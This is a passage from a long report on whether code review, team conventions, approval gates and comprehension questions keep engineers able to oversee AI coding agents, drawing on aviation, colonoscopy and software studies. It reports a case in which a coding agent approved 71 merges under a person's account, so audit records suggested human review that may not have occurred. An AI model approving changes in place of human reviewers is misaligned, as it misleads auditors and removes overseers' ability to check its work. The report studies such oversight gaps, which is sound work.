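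In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 195 respondents gave a substantive answer about how communication changes when they review AI-written code. Of these, 28% described such reviews as more direct or less concerned with teaching. One said that reviewing human work requires "explaining things so the author learns", whereas reviewing AI work is "purely transactional". The person operating the language model may be a trainee who needed the explanation, even though there is no point in encouraging the model itself.

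Far fewer people, 12 of 200, said they now give shorter, more procedural feedback or fewer educational comments. One of them still helps genuine newcomers, but first asks them to show that they understand the change. So mentoring seems to have weakened in some teams but not disappeared.

The reviewer might even learn more from AI-written code. In the same survey, 38% of the substantive answers mentioned having to work out missing intentions or context. Doing so resembles self-explanation, but someone with five pull requests to review may not have time for it. The reviewer may also find no reason for a choice if the agent copied a pattern that doesn't suit the project and nobody thought about it.

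### What reviewers ask for first

Many reviewers now set conditions before they will look at an AI-written change. In the survey, 67% wanted the automatic checks to pass first and 57% wanted a clear description of the change. An agent can meet both conditions even if its operator doesn't understand the change.

Other conditions concern who will answer for the code. Evidence that a known human would maintain it mattered to 42%, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. But an operator can promise to maintain code without knowing how it works, so the promise alone teaches them no more than an approval prompt does.

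The posts that Baltes and colleagues collected describe stricter rules, including a limit of 500 lines per pull request and a requirement that authors review their own changes first. One reviewer wrote, "I straight up asked them if they know what their code does." They didn't, and the reviewer refused the change.

Some teams have the author walk a colleague through the code live. This is a comprehension gate with a human examiner, and it seems the most likely of these requirements to teach the author something. Whoever explains the payment fix has to be ready to answer "what happens if the first reply never arrives?" But the posts only show that developers use or recommend walkthroughs. They don't compare the skills of people who give them with those of people who don't.

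### Moving judgment away from individual lines

*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (Stolze and Strässle, 2026) reports interviews with five practitioners, one of whom said that reviewing an AI-written implementation took three to four times as long as producing it. The study also drew on a survey of 50 computer science alumni, most of them senior engineers, technical leads or architects.

Stolze and Strässle describe a move towards "layered supervision". Teams write down more of their rules and design decisions before the agent starts. Automatic checks then reject code that breaks those rules, and people concentrate on whether the design makes sense and whether the team can maintain it. One interviewee no longer expected to understand every line, as long as the team could use tools such as logs and diagrams to work out what the system was doing when it needed to.

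Automating a repeated code review comment is often a good use of an experienced engineer's time. Suppose a reviewer used to explain, several times a month, why code that displays a page must not access the database directly. Once an automatic check blocks such code, the reviewer no longer needs to explain the rule, and the agent can respond to the failed check by itself. The software is better protected, but a beginner may never hear the reason for the rule.

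The work left to people is also the hardest to learn. Today's senior engineers developed their judgment about design partly by reading and writing many lines of code. Two of the five interviewees worried about whether less experienced developers could supervise this way. Another described AI-written code as "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". These are five people's accounts, and Stolze and Strässle didn't measure what anyone learned. Still, it is hard to see how a junior developer would acquire that judgment from a process designed to spare people the details.

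### When an agent also does the reviewing

A team can satisfy a review rule without anyone reading the code. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied 786 pull requests merged over twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London start-up where Manji is technical lead. The company builds credit-analysis software and was preparing for a security audit, so it wanted its records to show that a second person had approved each change.

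Those records were patchy at first. In the early weeks, only 103 of 391 merges had both an approval and a passing test for the exact version that went in. Most of the others had no approval from anyone but the author. The company then enforced the rule fully, and between 3 October and the middle of that month, all 263 merges into the main version of the software met both conditions. (These counts leave out routine updates by an automatic program.)

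In 71 of the 263 merges in October (27%), the only approval came from a coding agent using Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried marks showing that an agent had worked on it. An auditor reading the records would conclude that two people had been involved in every change.

For some of those 71 changes, Manji made the decision and had an agent pass it on. For others, Manji left the decision to an agent with instructions to look for problems. Neither Manji nor GitHub recorded which was which, so although the gate worked as intended, there is no way of knowing whether a person practised any judgment on a given change.

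The company's two other engineers gave most of the remaining approvals. At least one of them also uses agents, which read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. That engineer then checks the findings and decides what to do. When asked, the engineer reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line".

Someone who works this way practises checking whether a reported fault is real. They get less practice at noticing faults that nobody has reported, which is essential to oversight. As Manji points out, they may also share the agent's blind spots.

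Manji asked both engineers, separately, when review had made a difference, and both said it was when they tested a change against something outside the code in front of them. One had run a test five times and seen it fail three times, although it had passed the automatic check. The other mentioned trying boundary values, the extreme inputs at which programs often break. With the payment fix, a reviewer could make the fake payment server accept the first attempt but lose its reply, then count the charges it had recorded. That would expose the duplicate charge and probably teach the reviewer more than rereading the diff.

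By contrast, one engineer said that approving a change again after a routine update took "close to zero effort". GitHub had cancelled 106 approvals because the code changed afterwards, and in 29 of them the change only brought in recent work from the main version. Cancelling these approvals is a sound protection, since the combined code might behave differently, but it also creates more requests that people learn to approve without much thought.

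Good judgment can also be lost at the approval step. One engineer noticed a misleading figure and approved two changes on condition that the team fix it. The approval gate could record only a yes, so GitHub showed ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix.

### Code in a familiar form

Teams also enforce conventions about how code should look and where it should go, increasingly through instruction files that an agent loads automatically. The operator may only have to install the file, and all the agent's code then arrives in a form the team knows. If a shop keeps all its payment code in one folder and always creates payment labels in the same function, an operator knows where to look when a customer pays twice.

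Code review can help people understand code they didn't write. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, published in November 2026, describes a study of 14 developers in Bangladesh who built a small web application with their usual AI tools. Partway through, each developer had to explain, repair or change a piece of it. Those who had written the important code themselves went straight to the right file, while three developers couldn't find it.

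Two others had typed almost none of their code but found their way around it just as quickly. Their teams' shared instructions had made the agent use a structure they already knew. Another developer did well after deliberately reading the name of every function the agent generated. The researchers conclude that a shared convention can help developers understand code, as can writing the code or reading it carefully.

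The finding is plausible, but it rests on two people. One had six years' experience and made architectural decisions, and the other created instruction files for AI tools. They probably knew their teams' conventions very well before the session, so the convention let them use knowledge they already had. A new employee with the same file might have been as lost as the three who couldn't find the code. All three were juniors, although another junior, who had written the important code by hand, found it immediately.

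A familiar structure also helps more with finding code than with judging it. In the payment fix, the agent could put the label in the usual folder, use the usual function and still create a new label on every attempt. Code that looks right may even discourage an operator from checking it. The researchers tested people immediately after they built the application, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts or whether it carries over to a project with different conventions.

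The approach fails when the agent doesn't follow the convention or when the instructions are poor. One developer tried a ready-made file from a public website and got "wrong folder layout, unfamiliar component style, and inconsistent naming". The study also cites an analysis in which more than 99% of 238 instruction files broke at least one recommended practice. Many of those lapses may be minor, but teams seldom test these files the way they test code.

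Written guidance can also go out of date. Amazon says that one of its retail outages in early 2026 involved an engineer who followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an old internal wiki. It says AI-written code played no part in the outages it reviewed. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, so the *Vibe Coding* review's account of the company's "code safety reset" may be unreliable.

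### Which guardrails researchers have tested for learning

No one appears to have randomly assigned people to work with or without one of these guardrails and then given them an unaided test. Anthropic's experiment measured how well approval prompts stop dangerous commands. Manji checked whether merges had the required evidence. The surveys and interviews recorded what people said about their work.

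Two of the studies did measure understanding. But Qiao and colleagues varied Copilot rather than the tests, and the developers in Bangladesh brought their own conventions. Similarly, the more careful reviewers in Balepur and colleagues' study started with more knowledge.

Of the three, code review is probably the most likely to teach, because it can make people explain their reasoning and test it against someone else's. The support for this comes mainly from teams in which people wrote the code and other people read it. A company that relies on review to train junior engineers should check how often its reviews still work that way.

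## Do experienced supervisors keep skills they no longer use?

Most of the senior engineers who now supervise coding agents learned to program without them. They can spot a payment label in the wrong place partly because they have made that sort of mistake themselves. If they stop writing code, they may lose some of this ability, and a guardrail would then have to maintain an old skill rather than teach a new one. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, doctors and factory operators, because they have worked with automation for longer than programmers have worked with agents.

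### Why the work left to people gets harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in chemical plants and similar industries. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. A plant that needs a person to take over is probably behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual at that moment but hasn't had any practice from watching the machine.

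Bainbridge compares how operators move a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the output rises smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and the output swings around the target. After years of watching, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one and have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own misjudged corrections.

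To take over, operators need long-term knowledge of how the process behaves and current knowledge of what it is doing. Long-term knowledge develops through use and becomes harder to recall without it. To get a feel for the current state of the process, operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. At the online shop, an engineer repairing the payment system has to know why a missing reply differs from a failed payment and what the agent changed that morning. Practice without AI can preserve an engineer's long-term knowledge, but it does little to keep them up to date on the current state of the system.

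People can take over from automation badly even when their skills are intact. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload but left people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

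Careful watching isn't a reliable solution either. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Some plants made operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are, just as developers can click through approval prompts without reading them.

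Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The best automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely get to practise.

### How much people forget

In 1998, the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had stopped using a trained skill. They found almost no loss immediately after training, but an average loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, the average person then performed worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training. Skills declined more on mental tasks and tasks that demanded accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that demanded speed. Debugging is a mental task that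 demands accuracy, so programmers who stop doing it may be especially prone to losing the skill.

A later meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results. For gaps longer than a day, average losses ranged from 0.24 to 0.84, with no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) reports that earlier reviews drew on only a modest number of studies, most of them covering short gaps. A company can't use these figures to calculate how many months its engineers can go without debugging.

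They also describe people who stopped using a skill altogether, whereas an operator who supervises an agent still reads code, judges plans and occasionally fixes something by hand. To know whether that is enough practice to keep the skill, researchers have to test people who supervise automation every day.

### Pilots who noticed the fault but didn't solve it

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, about 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the planned route and guides the aircraft along it. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and graded how well the pilots flew. A copilot working with the researchers did routine jobs on request but never pointed out a problem.

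The pilots could still fly by hand. While approaching the airport area, they strayed from their assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot and 15% of the time without it or the display that suggests control movements, but the difference was not statistically significant. Partial automation can be harder to manage than full automation or none. When the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of speed assignments if they kept some of the automation on, compared with 6% if they used less of it.

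Navigating without the computer was much harder for them. All but one of the 16 pilots could still tune the older radio equipment and reach the first beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

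The researchers also made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the warnings that would normally identify such faults.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
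| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the faults, but they had more trouble diagnosing and correcting them. Some pilots correctly diagnosed the false airspeed readings, but too late. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 lowered the aircraft's nose, but only five added power.

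Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so the results don't show how well the same pilots would have done ten years earlier. Perhaps some had never been good at diagnosing strange instrument readings. A working group for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, cites the study as showing that mental skills "erode quickly", but a single test can't measure the speed of a decline. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment that tested pilots once they were proficient and again after four months without flying. They kept most of their hand-eye skill but became significantly worse at recalling procedures and tracking their position. Skill decay is therefore a plausible explanation for the airline pilots' mistakes, especially in navigation, which all 16 had once practised a lot and none still practised without the computer.

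Supervising the computer closely might have preserved those skills. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the flight management computer on, the pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 5% without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had lost the habit of following the flight. But less capable pilots might both let their minds wander more and make more mistakes, and 16 pilots are too few to tell these explanations apart.

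For a programmer, remembering exact syntax is probably closest to flying by hand, and an engineer who forgets it can look it up or ask the agent. Nobody can look up why customers are still paying twice when every test passes. Working that out is more like the diagnosis the pilots struggled with.

### Doctors on the days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. It compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards.

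The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, with an average of 27.6 years in practice. The result received a lot of attention as a sign that AI can quickly erode expert skill.

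It might be, but the examinations done with AI are a reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those, also below the 28.4% from before they had the AI. In randomised trials, this kind of AI has raised detection by about eight points on average. Either it helped much less in these centres, or something else was pushing detection down.

Poland also suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they couldn't check the second possibility. The largest falls also came at the centres that had started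 with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back anyway.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. If so, they may still have known what an adenoma looks like but searched less hard for one. Both are bad for patients, but a lapse in attention might need a different remedy from a loss of knowledge.

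The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A trial in Norway, which shares a researcher with that study, found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through about 5,000 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

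| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the results differ. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of attention among the Norwegians could have worn off. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegians had little chance to become dependent on the AI because they mostly ignored it, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The data are also consistent with a moderate loss of skill, since the plausible change in their odds of finding a polyp ranges from 24% lower to 12% higher.

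The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI but showed no clear lasting gain or loss after adjustment for differences between patients. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so this result is less certain.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), also found no decline in detection without AI. It covered 4,712 examinations over three years at a centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a small harm from AI.

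Routine use of AI may have made experienced endoscopists in Poland less attentive, but the evidence that it destroys their skill is weak. This is less reassuring for software, because an endoscopist with AI still steers the camera and inspects the whole bowel at every examination, while an operator who gives the payment fix to a coding agent may not do any of the equivalent work.

### Accountants and programmers

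Accounting may be a closer comparison because the software did the task itself. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They presumably saw the system's output throughout that time, so seeing finished work every day doesn't necessarily preserve the ability to produce it.

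Lenharo's article also presents Shen and Tamkin's experiment as evidence that AI is degrading software engineers' abilities. But the experiment tested how much people learned about Trio, a library they had never used, and someone can fail to learn a new library without losing any skill they already had.

To measure skill decay in experienced programmers, researchers would have to test their unaided debugging, let them delegate to agents for months, test them again, and compare the results with those of similar programmers who kept writing code. The experiments in which people used AI freely didn't do this. The accountants' case is a reason to take the possibility of decay seriously, but the size of any loss in programmers is unknown.

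### Giving the task back for ten minutes

If supervision alone doesn't maintain people's skills, an employer could regularly have them do the task themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried this in a flight simulation. For three half-hour sessions, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to catch any engine faults it missed. In the middle of the second session, some participants had to monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again.

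Everyone was poor at catching the faults the automation missed during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, participants caught significantly more of them than a control group whose automation had stayed on. A US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, describes an experiment of the same design with 18 people who weren't pilots, who caught about 35% of the missed faults before the manual period and about 62% after it. Experienced pilots started higher and also improved.

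The benefit faded, but a second manual period restored it. In the Navy experiments, it made little difference whether everyone had to take a turn at manual control or only those who had monitored poorly. In preliminary results from a related steering experiment, people did worse the more often control switched between them and the computer.

These are good results for a rule that takes ten minutes to follow. But people don't forget how to watch an engine gauge in 40 minutes, so the manual period probably worked by renewing their attention or reminding them what a fault looks like. The researchers measured only how well people monitored the automation for the rest of the experiment, so the results don't show that occasional manual work preserves a skill over several years.

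They apply most directly to an operator who watches an agent work or approves a long run of commands. Doing one step by hand might make that person more alert for the next half hour. An operator who comes back to a finished diff has a different task, because the code doesn't change while they read it.

### What aviation asks pilots to practise

Aviation has tried to prevent longer-term decay, partly through rules about recent experience. When Casner and colleagues wrote their paper, US pilots who hadn't flown for six months could no longer fly on instruments alone, while they could still fly by sight without passengers for almost two years after their last flight. The limit is stricter for the more mentally demanding kind of flying, which fits the research on forgetting. But an airline pilot who flies every week is well within both limits, even if the computer does nearly all the navigating.

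Regulators have issued a good deal of advice on that problem. According to the NBAA (2013), a business aviation association, the FAA recommended in an alert that pilots turn off the autopilot and fly by hand when their workload was low. Werfelman (2017) reported another alert, in which the FAA asked airlines to encourage manual flying in both training and normal operations. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) also recommends practices for manual flying and for monitoring the automation. EASA, the European regulator, also wants airlines to balance automation with manual skill, but the recommendations in its bulletin aren't mandatory.

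Even so, pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes of the average flight, according to data in RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for the Americas. Without earlier figures, we can't tell whether the advice increased manual flying.

The type of practice may matter more than the time spent on it. Of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study, 11 at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp. Only two also turned off the display that suggests control movements, and none practised navigating without the computer. They practised the skill that had lasted best and neglected the one that gave them the most trouble. A company that makes its engineers write some code by hand every Friday could easily make the same mistake if they spend the time on simple functions and never trace a difficult fault.

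Medical organizations have started to make similar recommendations. The European transplant society's position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, calls for periodic "AI-off" practice. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't show that the practice works or how much of it doctors need. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there was no established solution to deskilling.

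### Refresher training in process plants

Bainbridge proposed letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Where that would be absurd or dangerous, they should practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators who need fast, accurate reactions have to train on a realistic one.

Diagnosis takes more than memorising what known faults look like. Bainbridge cites research in which simple pictures were enough to train people to recognise some faults visible on a steady control panel. People needed a dynamic simulator to learn to recognise faults that develop over time. Neither kind of training prepared operators well for faults they had never seen.

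The pilots' results provide some support for this. Seven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but these seven handled the three failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

At the online shop, an annual exercise about double charges would mainly teach engineers to recognise double charges. Bainbridge recommends training in general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee doesn't. The shop could take an old incident from another team, remove the explanation, and have the engineer work from the customers' complaints to the cause. The engineer would then practise deciding where to look.

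### False threats in airport X-rays

Airport screeners can look at bags for months without finding a real weapon, and practice outside normal work only partly solves this problem. Some X-ray systems therefore insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then tell the screener that it was a test and whether they caught it. This gives screeners regular practice and feedback, and lets managers see who is missing threats.

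Bainbridge discussed creating extra events to keep people alert, but warned against artificially making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Inserting a weapon avoids most of this problem because it makes the bags seem more dangerous without making the X-ray machine seem less reliable.

Planting bugs in an agent's code can mislead operators about the agent they have to judge. Suppose a good agent makes a serious mistake in one change out of 200, and the company plants a serious bug in one out of 20. Operators will see about eleven times as many faults as the agent produces. They may check more carefully, as intended, or waste time redoing work that was fine. Telling them afterwards which bugs were planted would help, as long as they remember it when deciding how far to trust the agent.

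The airport's false weapon exists only on the screen, but a planted bug that a reviewer misses could also reach customers unless the system removes it before the merge. Anthropic's test of approval prompts avoided this risk by using a harmless fake. However, one fake per person is enough to measure attention but not to train it. A regular programme of fakes would be closer to what airport screeners do.

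High scores on inserted threats also wouldn't show that a person had kept the whole skill. A screener needs to recognise a threat and stop the bag, but an engineer who spots a planted bug may still be unable to repair a payment system during an outage.

### How much of this applies to software

Commercial aircraft and chemical plants run for long periods without intervention, but operators of coding agents still get practice by rejecting plans, sending work back and repairing code by hand. Bainbridge made the same point about plants with frequent alarms, whose operators got plenty of experience in controlling and thinking about the process during normal work. As agents improve, their operators will get less practice. The pilots' experience may therefore be a better guide to software in a few years than to software now, and a company that arranges practice only after its engineers start to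 struggle will be too late.

Skills also change faster in software than in flying. The basic principles of flight have stayed the same for as long as people have flown, whereas a programmer may use a library for three years and never need it again. Forgetting that library is harmless, and some of the older navigation methods in the simulator may likewise no longer be worth every pilot's time. Required practice should concentrate on skills that have changed much less than the tools, rather than on everything an engineer could do in 2023. These include understanding why a repeated request can charge a customer twice and testing one explanation at a time.

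Realistic practice is much easier to arrange in software than in aviation, and its main drawback is the time it takes. Casner and colleagues needed a full 747 simulator at a NASA research centre, but an engineer can copy the shop's code, turn off the agent and look for a real fault from last year without endangering anyone. Engineers can even do ordinary work by hand, since nothing reaches customers until the team merges and releases it.

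A practice exercise can't reproduce everything, though. In a real outage, customers are complaining, and the engineer may be looking at thousands of lines that an agent wrote and nobody has read. Engineers who have kept up their debugging skills still have to find out what the system is doing, which is the second kind of knowledge in Bainbridge's account. They can often gain time by restoring an earlier version, which a pilot in the air can't do. But if the faulty version has already charged thousands of customers twice, restoring the old code won't refund them, and someone will have to work out which payments were real.

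## How should a guardrail meant to teach be built and tested?

A coding tool could give engineers regular practice by making them explain or predict something about the agent's work. The builders of such a guardrail must decide whether it stops the work, which changes it covers, when the question appears and who marks the answer. No one appears to have compared these options in a trial with professional developers, so builders have to rely on small studies and guesses about how busy people will behave.

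### Blocking or optional

In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy Accenture argue against blocking. They want to restore incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up while working on something else. A developer searching for a way to retry a failed payment might read about three methods and remember two, while one who gives the problem to an agent gets a working method and may not read about any.

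Their system, SHIELD, is an add-on for the code editor VS Code that follows a coding agent and offers the developer short lessons about what it did. It has six design principles. Lessons should be about the code the developer has just dealt with (contextual) and draw on the agent's own reasoning (grounded). They should wait in a side panel (ambient), appear only when there is something worth learning (selective), and suit what the developer already knows (adaptive). The system should also check whether the developer learned anything (closed-loop).

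A gate that blocks every change breaks at least two of these principles. It interrupts people who are concentrating, and it makes them answer questions about things they already know. Mehra and colleagues expect developers to start ignoring a system that prompts them too often.

Their example is close to the online shop's problem. A developer asks Claude Code to fix the way a program retries messages from a payment service. The agent replaces a fixed waiting time with one that grows after each failure and varies at random, so that many programs don't all retry at the same moment. SHIELD then works as follows:

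1. Claude Code records what it changed, why, which alternatives it considered and how confident it is.
2. SHIELD lists the concepts involved and compares them with a map of what the developer knows. It can build the first version of this map from code the developer wrote without AI.
3. It drops any concept that is too simple, already familiar or unlikely to be useful elsewhere.
4. For a concept that remains, it puts a question in a queue, and the developer answers in their own words whenever they like.
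5. An AI model judges whether the answer shows full, partial or no understanding. In the example it shows partial understanding, so the developer gets a short lesson.
6. A final question checks whether the lesson worked, and the result updates the map.

Nobody has tested whether SHIELD, an early prototype, teaches anything. Mehra and colleagues report only "promising feedback" from people inside their company, and plan to run user studies.

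SHIELD takes its material from the agent's reasoning, so it could pass on the agent's mistakes, and a trial should also check for this. In the shop's payment fix, the agent would presumably have recorded that a label on each attempt stops the double charges, and a lesson based on that record would teach the developer the same mistake. The map may also mislead, because a developer who used a concept five years ago may no longer understand it.

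A bigger problem is that developers can leave the queued questions unanswered, and those who most need them may be the most likely to skip them. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who skipped review tended to know less to begin with. One student who used an agent rarely reviewed the code despite knowing that this would be "detrimental in the long run", so a reminder would not have been enough.

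Some early evidence supports using compulsory steps to teach. In *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?*, Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. They describe the work as a proof of concept and the results as early evidence that AI tools can promote indirect learning.

A company could combine the two approaches by requiring an answer before the merge but letting developers choose when to give it, so they can finish a train of thought first. This seems a better starting point than a window that interrupts every edit or a queue that nobody has to open, though it too needs testing.

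### Making changes easier to see

Some developers may skip review because a diff of several hundred lines is hard to read. If so, a better display might help them without forcing them to do anything. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that draws a project as a map of up to eight main parts, with arrows showing how they work together. The map highlights the parts an agent has just changed, and the developer can click on one to see more detail or request a change.

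Sixteen developers were randomly assigned to use either the map with a chat panel or the chat panel alone. Everyone used a coding agent to add three features, each building on the last, to a program that converts text into web pages. They then answered questions about the project.

| Median result, unless stated | With the map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
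| Group's total points on those features for how parts relate | 37 | 27 |
| Group's total points on those features for where code is | 7 | 17 |
| Extra time on later tasks, compared with the first | 0.4 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Trust in the agent, from 4 to 20 | 17 | 18 |

The map seems to have changed what people learned more than how much they learned. Chou and colleagues point out that a developer can search for a forgotten location, but working out how several parts fit together may mean reading many files. For a supervisor, that is probably a good trade. But each group had eight people, so even this difference could be due to chance. The steadier pace is the clearest result, although Chou and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

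Both groups understood little of what they had built. Every developer passed all the automatic tests on all three tasks, yet the typical score on questions about their work was below 40%, even though they could look at the project while answering. People in both groups had pasted the instructions straight into the agent, so neither interface could do much to help them think.

Developers may also ignore a display. The map updated 19 times to show which parts the agent had changed, but developers inspected an affected part before their next request only nine times. All eight developers admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

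*Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar display for a week with 12 developers working on their own projects. The display compares a program's structure before and after an agent's edit and marks what the agent added, changed or removed. One developer asked an agent to make an app "more robust" and saw from the display that the agent had also deleted a warning sound. Another asked an agent to split a program into new modules, noticed that no new parts had appeared, and then found that the attempt had broken the code.

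Ten of the 12 said the display made them more confident in their own understanding, while only two said it increased their trust in the agent. This is encouraging for oversight, but the study had no comparison group and didn't test what anyone understood. Eight found the display most useful at specific moments, mainly after large changes, rather than throughout their work. Those might also be good moments for a gate to show the developer a question, with the display open to help answer it.

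### Before or after the code appears

A gate can show its question before or after the developer sees the agent's code. A question shown beforehand makes developers think of their own approach, while one shown afterwards makes them deal with the code that will run. Kazemitabaar and colleagues' two experiments don't settle which teaches more, because questions before the code had the best results in one and the worst in the other.

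For oversight, a short question at each point may work better than a long one at either. Before the agent starts on the payment fix, the operator could say what must stay the same when the shop repeats a payment. If the agent's code then gives every attempt a new label, the operator could check it against that answer. Without the first question, the agent's version might look reasonable.

Compulsory questions could also replace checks that people would have made anyway. In a study by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, students with no compulsory activity ran the AI's code 3.9 times on average. Those who had to trace the code's steps ran it 0.6 times afterwards, and those who had to hunt for planted errors ran it once. These students had already run the code or watched it run during the activity, so running it less afterwards may have done no harm, but a company should check whether its gate reduces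 ordinary testing.

### Every change or a sample

VibeCheck's trial gives a rough idea of how much time a gate takes. The novices spent a median of 14.2 minutes at the gate and met it 6.6 times on average, which comes to 2.15 minutes each time. At that rate, a developer with 25 AI-written changes a week would spend about 54 minutes explaining them all, and a team of ten would spend nine hours. Gating one change in five would take each developer about 11 minutes a week, or less than two hours for the whole team.

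These estimates could be far off for professionals, who often make larger changes than novices but may also explain them faster. Explaining only a sample of changes takes a fifth of the time, but nobody knows whether people learn a fifth as much or nearly as much.

Asking developers to explain a sample of changes might teach them more than the sample's size suggests, if they can't predict which changes will be chosen. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments, with 172 people in each, in which handing work to a tool improved performance but left people worse at a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance, the harm almost disappeared, even though they still had to use the tool. If the same applies to code, developers who know they could be questioned might also read changes that the gate never asks about. The gate would have to choose the sample after the agent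 finishes, so that nobody knows in advance which changes it will ask about.

A purely random sample would miss four-fifths of the dangerous changes. The online shop would do better to ask about every change to its payment code and a random few of the rest.

### Who marks the answer, and when the questions stop

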